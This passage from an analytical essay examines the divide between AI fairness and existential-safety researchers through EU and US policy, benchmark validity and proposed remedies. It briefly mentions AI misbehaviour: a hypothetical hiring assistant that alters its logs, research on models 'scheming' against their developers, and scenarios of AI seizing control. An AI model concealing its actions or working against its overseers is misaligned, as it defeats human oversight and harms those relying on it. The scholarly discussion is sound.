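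They justified this by citing the governor's experts, who had recommended that legislators concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to that of earlier technologies. For example, a search engine can point someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but an advanced model might explain how to make a new one. Discrimination is harder to present as a marginal risk, because employers discriminated long before they had computers. The best answer is that one model can make decisions for thousands of employers at once, so a person rejected by one of them can be rejected by the others too. Objectors in Brussels had made much the same argument a few months earlier.

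### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the models' advanced capabilities and can spread widely. It counts harm to fundamental rights alongside harm to health, safety and public security. A code of practice drafted by outside experts gives companies one way to show that they comply.

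Discrimination became less prominent as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted. The first draft listed it last among the risks and treated it narrowly, as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, complained (CDT 2024). The second draft split the list in two and put large-scale discrimination among the "additional" risks. The third draft, published in March 2025, left it in an appendix of risks that companies might consider. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT's European office told Euronews (2025) that this confirmed what many people had feared.

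The drafters had three main reasons. They wanted to let companies build on their existing safety plans. They thought discrimination was easier to deal with in finished products, which other parts of the AI Act and other laws already covered. They also read the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" strictly, as excluding harms that less capable models could cause just as well.

CDT's joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) answered that only one of the companies' existing plans seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Adopting those plans as the standard would have let companies decide what safety covers. Abbott had observed outsiders taking over contested work in this way, and the companies could have done the same while fairness and existential safety researchers were still arguing about definitions.

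The argument about other laws was stronger, but CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) described its gaps in detail. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk products such as hiring software. But if a small firm builds its hiring screener on a large company's model, and the bias comes from the model, the firm can measure the bias and perhaps reduce it, but it cannot retrain the model. The draft did not require the large company to tell the firm how it had looked for bias in the training data. The EU's law on online platforms would not help much either, because its duty to assess risks to rights applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

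CDT also tried to make its case under the drafters' strict reading. It cited research finding that increasing a model's size can make it more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even as it gets better at understanding the dialect. If so, at least one kind of discrimination grows with capability.

People who had negotiated the AI Act also objected. Fortune (2025) published a letter from current and former lawmakers to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology. The lawmakers wrote that they had never meant to make it voluntary for companies to address risks to rights and democracy, and warned that an AI provider with extreme political views might distort elections. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators and the letter's first signatory, told Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker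 draft.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, signed the joint letter, as did the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights organisation 5Rights. The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks that work on dangers from very capable AI, also signed it. The dispute was therefore not simply between fairness researchers and existential safety researchers.

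The objectors won a partial improvement. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July, sets out two ways a risk can count as systemic.

Companies that sign the code have to assess four risks for every model it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people.

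When companies list the risks their model might pose, they must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. They then decide for themselves which of these risks are systemic, and a risk only qualifies if it is specific to advanced capabilities. A company could therefore exclude discrimination if it decides that its model is no more biased than older software. The EU's AI Office can limit this discretion by sending companies information that they have to take into account.

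The code also uses both main senses of alignment. Samwald and colleagues list "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" as separate tendencies that may make a model dangerous, and their example of the second is disregard for fundamental rights. Discriminatory bias has its own entry. The code therefore counts a model that ignores people's rights as misaligned, as many fairness researchers had argued it should. But it treats misalignment only as a possible source of risk. It lists misalignment again under loss of control, so a company must look into a model's disregard for rights if this might lead to humans losing control of the model. If the only likely result is unfair hiring, the company first has to decide whether that risk is systemic.

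This decision affects who gets hired to test models. People who test a model for a systemic risk need expertise in that risk, which they can show with a doctorate, peer-reviewed publications, a widely used test they developed or three years' experience in a relevant field. Companies normally have to bring in outside testers as well. Every company that signs will create some demand for specialists in cyberattacks and loss of control, but it will need fairness auditors only if it decides that discrimination is a systemic risk.

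The result is close to what Abbott calls a division of labour. The code covers catastrophic risks, and rules for finished products cover most discrimination. The division is incomplete because nobody is clearly responsible for bias that starts in the underlying model.

Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, chaired one of the working groups behind this part of the code. The signatories of the joint letter blamed heavy pressure on the chairs to cut the code down so that more companies would sign. That explanation fits better than boundary-work by existential safety researchers to push discrimination aside, though both could have played a part. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, called biased outputs an established harm, and the signatories quoted it against the third draft.

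### From safety to security

Officials do not always have to choose between definitions. Wang describes AI safety as a boundary object that different groups can share. His example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, in which "safe" AI covered civil rights, lost jobs, biological weapons and foreign companies' training of large models, so a civil rights lawyer and a biologist could both find their work in it.

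People also used the shared vocabulary to disagree. In a speech in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened, Vice-President Kamala Harris asked whether an abusive partner's threat to a woman with fake explicit photographs is not "existential for her". Wang reads this as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety, and thinks that treating the word "safety" as open to dispute keeps more people in the debate.

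Using "safety" to cover many aims works in speeches and in an order with room for a long list. It works less well in a statute, where legislators need a threshold, as both California bills show. The word's breadth also gives a new government many reasons to dislike it.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons remained among its priorities. Both governments kept some of the subjects that worry existential safety researchers, but presented them as matters of national security.

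Journalists had reported in March that the American institute's research partners received a new agreement that dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. The change applied to one agreement with outside partners and was not a government-wide ban on the words. But it removed the vocabulary of both communities at once, and whoever made it apparently saw no important difference between the two.

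Bias remained a concern in American policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order treated diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of bias, whereas the Blueprint had treated discrimination against minorities as the problem. A model could therefore meet one document's standard for unbiased AI and fail the other's.

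David Krueger argues in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that the Trump administration and technology interests conflated AI safety with "wokeness" in order to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks this was easier because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early alignment work on language models. Anthropic's definition of a harmless assistant, for example, ruled out discrimination. He attributes some of the rebranding of AI safety as "AI security" to this tactic, but he is unsure how well it worked.

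The March agreement supports his account. The new names support it less well, because work on weapons and cyberattacks continued after the change while work on discrimination was dropped. A wish to look tough on security, or to reassure companies, would explain the renamings about equally well.

### Alliances over state laws

Groups from both sides could expect less from the federal government, so they had reason to protect the states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Opponents included the AI Now Institute, which works on present harms, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on extinction risk. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban.

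The members of this alliance could oppose the ban without sharing a definition of safety, because it would have blocked state laws on both hiring software and biological weapons. Agreeing to support a particular law is harder, because its text has to specify which harms it covers.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than 50 supporters of SB 53, including the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Redwood Research and the centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. The list also included Anthropic, the state's labour federation, the service workers' union SEIU California, Oakland Privacy and several children's groups. The opponents were mainly business associations, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

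Neither the AI Now Institute nor Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, was on either list. Their absence does not mean they disliked the bill, since many organisations never take a formal position on a state law. But the lists are better evidence of an alliance between existential safety groups and unions, privacy campaigners and parents than of one between existential safety researchers and fairness researchers.

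The law ignores most of AI's effects on workers, but unions had other reasons to support it. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks, although late amendments excluded contractors. If the state provides the money, it also creates a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing centre meant to be "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Unions get three seats, a group that includes ethicists and consumer advocates gets three, and universities, laboratories and technical experts get the remaining eight. The ethicists can help decide who uses the state's computers, but the law gives them no role in judging whether a company's model is safe.

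## What the split cost each side

Judging how the split harmed each side means comparing what happened with a history nobody has observed, in which fairness researchers and existential safety researchers worked together from the start. If fairness researchers had little influence over a company's chatbot, for example, the split contributed to this only if cooperating with existential safety researchers would have given them more.

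A convincing claim that the split harmed either side needs evidence of a loss and a reason to think that cooperation would have prevented it. Evidence of losses is fairly easy to find. The best evidence about cooperation comes from the few occasions when the two groups worked together.

### Fairness researchers

Alignment teams at AI companies developed the methods that turned language models into products, and people outside those teams had little say in how the teams used these methods. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) warn of one possible result in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, their report on the Stanford workshop for both communities. If the people who judge a model's answers are unrepresentative, training can make the model less useful to minorities and add to the biases it learned from its training text.

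Google DeepMind's focus groups and Anthropic's consultation with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans gave people other than the developers some say over the rules for models. Both produced rules that differed in important ways from the developers' own. But Anthropic's model trained on the public's rules was only slightly less biased than the one trained on the company's. Fairness researchers may therefore have lost a good deal of say over the rules but much less influence over how models behave, at least as measured by the one bias test Anthropic used.

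The companies also stayed in charge of both projects, and some people at the workshop doubted that companies should run democratic exercises. Nathan Lambert of the research institute AI2 pointed out that most reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer, are proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine them. Friendlier relations with existential safety researchers would not alone have given fairness researchers access to those models. The loss of influence is well documented, but the companies' control explains more of it than the split does.

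Access to laboratories and government is a similar case. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, safety researchers at the leading companies persuaded their employers to set aside substantial computing power for alignment. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote that companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harm from existing products. As Britain prepared for the Bletchley summit, the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* questioned whether hiring technical experts alone would make AI safe.

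The split probably mattered more in government than in companies, because ministers who wanted advice on "AI safety" could easily find a community that already used that name. But after Google dismissed the leaders of its Ethical AI team, some fairness researchers valued independence more than access, with good reason, and closer ties with existential safety researchers would not have changed that.

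The third claimed cost is that fairness researchers were slow to study rapidly improving systems. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) had argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that people working on immediate problems could benefit from the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Raji and colleagues instead dismissed the fear of losing control as premature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that several newer methods appear almost only in safety papers, including tracing a model's internal circuits and monitoring the reasoning it writes before answering. An auditor without these methods could check the hiring assistant's selection rates, but would be less prepared to find out why it had altered its logs.

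Fairness researchers were late to consider what much more capable models might do, although they had studied existing language models early. "Stochastic Parrots" appeared more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, but papers on jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) have only recently begun to appear at their conferences. This delay is easier to attribute to the split than the other two losses, because researchers could read forecasts about future models without a company's permission. Even without the split, though, some fairness researchers would not have believed the forecasts.

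### Existential safety researchers

Existential safety researchers had few methods for deciding whose values a machine should follow. In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Gillian Hadfield, who studies how AI could learn social norms, blamed this on their neglect of the social sciences. She thought researchers with technical training often assume that everyone shares some list of "human values", while social scientists see norms as patterns that people maintain through their behaviour. For example, many signs telling people to wear masks stayed up after the pandemic, but people knew they no longer had to obey them, except perhaps in a hospital. A machine that learned the rules from the signs would wrongly conclude that people still had to wear masks.

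Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already proved a result that makes this gap look dangerous. If a person cares about several things and a system's goal includes only some of them, then under mild assumptions the system will eventually make that person's situation arbitrarily bad, because it takes resources from whatever its goal leaves out. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the same reasoning to a group of people who each care about something different.

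Suppose a system divides 100 units of effort equally among four people's concerns. If developers score it on only three of them, it can raise its score by giving those three about 33 units each and the fourth nothing. The fourth person loses what she had and also misses out on the gains. Where things can keep getting worse, as with pollution or debt, her loss has no limit. Some people at the workshop replied that the conclusion may not follow if the concerns are connected, for instance if the other three people's plans fail without hers.

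The best-supported cost to existential safety researchers is that they made little use of methods fairness researchers had for involving the people an AI system affects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found such methods almost entirely absent from safety papers. The main argument against calling this a cost is that MIRI deliberately postponed the question of values because it thought time was short. Someone who believes that nobody can yet make a machine pursue any goal reliably has good reason to solve that problem first.

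The evidence that existential safety researchers lost allies is weaker. Eight of the 17 people in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought their field was too insular, and two of those eight were concerned about its relations with AI ethics. Those two said colleagues had been too quick to dismiss worries about racism, sexism and concentrated power because extinction seemed infinitely more important. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that both communities want more testing, independent audits and rules against releasing systems that fail safety criteria.

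The 17 were an unrepresentative sample, because all of them took existential risk seriously and nobody from MIRI, which several of them criticised, was available for an interview. Existential safety researchers have also found other allies, such as the unions and privacy groups that supported SB 53 and the conservatives who signed the call to ban superintelligence. Some of those conservatives might have stayed away from a movement that also campaigned against discrimination. It is therefore unclear whether existential safety researchers lost more support than they gained.

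They also lost outside criticism of their evidence. Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments, particularly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early work, saying that researchers then had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. But a close community can misread experiments too. In 2025 Summerfield and colleagues compared research on "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, with research on apes' language 50 years earlier. They warned that people who fear rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. Transformer quotes their remark that the scheming papers mostly come from "a small set of overlapping authors".

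Publishing outside conferences has advantages, because conferences are slow and their reviewers are often overworked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". There is good evidence that the work lacks outside scrutiny, since many insiders complain about it, but psychologists or statisticians could have provided that scrutiny as well as fairness researchers. Fairness researchers did have particular experience in asking what a test measures.

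### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Psychologists have studied this problem since at least 1955, when Cronbach and Meehl wrote about qualities that nobody can measure directly. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a test called HarmBench, uses the word "construct" for the quality that a score is supposed to measure. A score has construct validity if it tracks that quality. A test of a model's honesty can't measure honesty directly and has to infer it from a set of answers.

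Fairness researchers applied this idea to their own tests first. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes a 2021 audit by Blodgett and colleagues of four widely used fairness benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). They catalogued the benchmarks' pitfalls, including failures to state clearly what was being measured. If a test's designers have not decided what counts as a stereotype, a lower score may show only that a model avoids certain sentences.

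According to *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. One of these was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on another test, MACHIAVELLI, correlated negatively with capability, so it apparently measured something else.

The table shows how such a check works, with invented rankings of five models in which 1 is the best.

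| Model | General ability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Fifth | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of *n* models, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For test A, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For test B, they add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. Test A may still be a good test, because more capable models might really be more honest. But a company could improve its score on test A by building a more capable model without doing any safety work.

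The two teams asked the same question but used different methods. Blodgett and colleagues examined the tests' contents and what the test creators had written about them, while Ren and colleagues compared scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains that a thorough check needs both kinds of evidence. The tasks should cover the subject, and the scores should correlate with scores on related tests but not on unrelated ones. Each field had therefore developed part of a method that both needed.

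Later studies found what was missing on each side. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and examined BBQ, a test of bias. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched their rankings on tests of reasoning more closely than their rankings on other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had found much the same weakness in safety tests. Anthropic's model with the public's rules had also shown slightly less bias on BBQ, but the finding about accuracy does not directly concern BBQ's separate bias score.

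Five years after the fairness audit, many designers of safety tests still had not said clearly what they were measuring. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 79 of the benchmarks it reviewed (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, and that 143 (68%) tested models with isolated single exchanges. Such a test would probably miss an assistant that behaves well in one conversation but alters its logs over a week of work.

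AI researchers in general neglected the problem too, so the split may not explain these five years. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles from leading conferences and reviewed 445 that presented benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which treats bad tests as a matter of power and injustice, reports that more than half used a disputed definition of what they measured or gave no definition. The dates also do not show that Ren and colleagues overlooked the earlier audit, or that safety researchers would have acted on it in 2021.

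Some delay and duplication are still likely. Among the few papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not class as disengaged, about three-quarters of those from each field discussed or questioned what safety evaluations can establish. The two researchers consider a joint account of what these evaluations can establish the biggest opportunity for cooperation.

Researchers have begun to borrow from both sides without merging the fields. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites both the comparison with ape research and a 2025 paper on AI evaluation as a social-science measurement problem. The 2025 paper's authors include Blodgett and Solon Barocas, a founder of the workshop that became FAccT.

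### A word left to companies

When scores on a safety test rise with general ability, a company can also describe an ordinary product improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". Transformer uses the word for a different practice, in which companies warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then cite their own research as the reason they should be allowed to build it. In both cases, the company benefits from deciding for itself what counts as safety.

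If the two communities had agreed on a definition of "alignment" and a set of tests, they could have more effectively criticised companies that departed from them. Instead, the companies wrote their own definitions and influenced what their researchers published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that comments from outside the research team were mostly about how a paper would look and rarely about its rigour.

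But alignment researchers helped to write the companies' definitions, and a united field would still have needed the companies' consent to access most models. The dispute over the European code of practice is the closest thing to a test of what unity could achieve. Groups concerned with present harms and groups concerned with very capable AI objected together and won a partial improvement. Cooperation therefore seems to help a little, so this cost of the split is plausible but probably modest.

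### What each side gained from separation

Specialisation is the most obvious benefit of the split. Researchers who study deceptive models need years of practice examining the insides of neural networks, while those who work with rejected job applicants need interviewing skills and the applicants' trust. A single field might have trained everyone in a little of both, or let the larger group set the standards for hiring and publication. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who want more cooperation, accept that a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of research.

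Researchers who work independently are less likely to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they share all their assumptions, they both miss it 30% of the time. Doubts about AI tests are more convincing because some researchers reached them by studying bias and others by studying capability.

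Separation also protected some criticism. Three people in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought their community was too close to the leading AI companies, and Gleave wanted more voices independent of corporate interests. Fairness researchers at universities and independent institutes could attack alignment methods without worrying about a safety funder or a future job at Anthropic. In a merged field, some of those critics might have kept quiet, although there is no way to measure how much criticism would have been lost.

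People inside AI companies also notice such problems. Weidinger and her colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, wrote in their list of risks that methods for reducing toxic speech could bias models against marginalised groups. A company can employ critics of its own methods, but it can also dismiss them, as the events at Google show.

These benefits mostly come from having separate teams with separate funders. Few depend on the teams ignoring each other's published results, so the sides could have kept most of the benefits and still avoided some duplicated work.

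### Five proposed remedies

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called the divide "a mistake" and asked each side to take the other's work seriously. Fairness researchers would benefit from forecasts, and existential safety researchers would see how today's policies and collaborations could affect the distant future. This exchange would help with late engagement and duplicated methods, and would require almost nothing of either side. It would not give fairness researchers any more say over how companies train models. In Abbott's terms, it is advisory jurisdiction in both directions, because each community comments on work that the other still controls. Either side can easily ignore the other's advice, though, and most papers in both fields still never mention the other field.

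*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) blames part of the conflict on the labels "near-term" and "long-term". It replaces them with four questions about a piece of research: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Because each answer lies on a scale, the scheme covers neglected subjects such as the lasting inequality that today's algorithms might cause.

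Their example of a misunderstanding is a 2016 exchange about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The real disagreement was about whether working on the danger was important and feasible at the time.

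Clearer questions would prevent some pointless arguments of this kind and expose gaps between the fields. They would do less to resolve disagreements over values, because someone who prioritises the worst-off people alive today can understand a longtermist and still want the money to go elsewhere. The closest thing to a settlement is a division of labour among many specialties instead of two camps.

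Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, were more concerned with lost political influence. They worried that policymakers would treat quarrelling researchers as interest groups instead of experts. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people support the same decision without agreeing on the reasons. It suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute will not end soon. For example, both communities might support limits on hidden systems that influence how people think, one to stop surveillance and manipulation now and the other to keep a future regime from using such systems to make its values permanent.

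They offer historical cases as evidence. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to promote political engagement with their technology. A few chosen cases cannot show that unity decided the outcome, since the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to sign the treaty. The 2025 campaign against the ban on state AI laws is a closer example.

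Such agreements amount to a division of labour that the parties renegotiate for each policy. The agreements could win back lost allies, but they would not improve anyone's standards of evidence. Stix and Maas also warn that an agreement may break down unexpectedly, cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy, or be too vague to commit anyone to anything.

Lazar and Nelson went further, arguing that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying the technology's risks as part of the social systems around it. For the hiring assistant, researchers would study the model, the manager who relies on it and the applicants who cannot appeal. This approach would bring social scientists into decisions about what counts as safe, which addresses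 both the safety field's weak tools for questions of value and fairness researchers' lack of access.

Whether this arrangement treats the two sides as equals depends on who sets the goal. If social scientists define safety and engineers carry it out, technical researchers become subordinate, and the reverse can also happen. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses "safety" to mean existential safety when it argues that safety is expensive and that companies lack the incentive to pay for it. Social science would then serve a goal that one community had already chosen. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* looks for questions that interest both groups, which is closer to a division of labour between equals.

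In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to connect the dangers that concern each side. Existential catastrophe is usually seen as a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. Kasirzadeh describes a second route, in which smaller harms accumulate until society can no longer recover from a shock. In her scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights have destroyed people's trust in institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

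She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but most societies recovered from it, so it is little help in judging whether a collapse would be permanent. She responds to the objection that such a process is too complicated to predict by saying that researchers should monitor and simulate it. Until they do, nobody can say how likely this route is.

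Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced systems, along with a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find. Together they are meant to catch dangers that neither community's list of risks covers. This is a division of labour in Abbott's full sense, because each part needs the other. It could become subordination if officials came to value work on discrimination only because it helps prevent a collapse.
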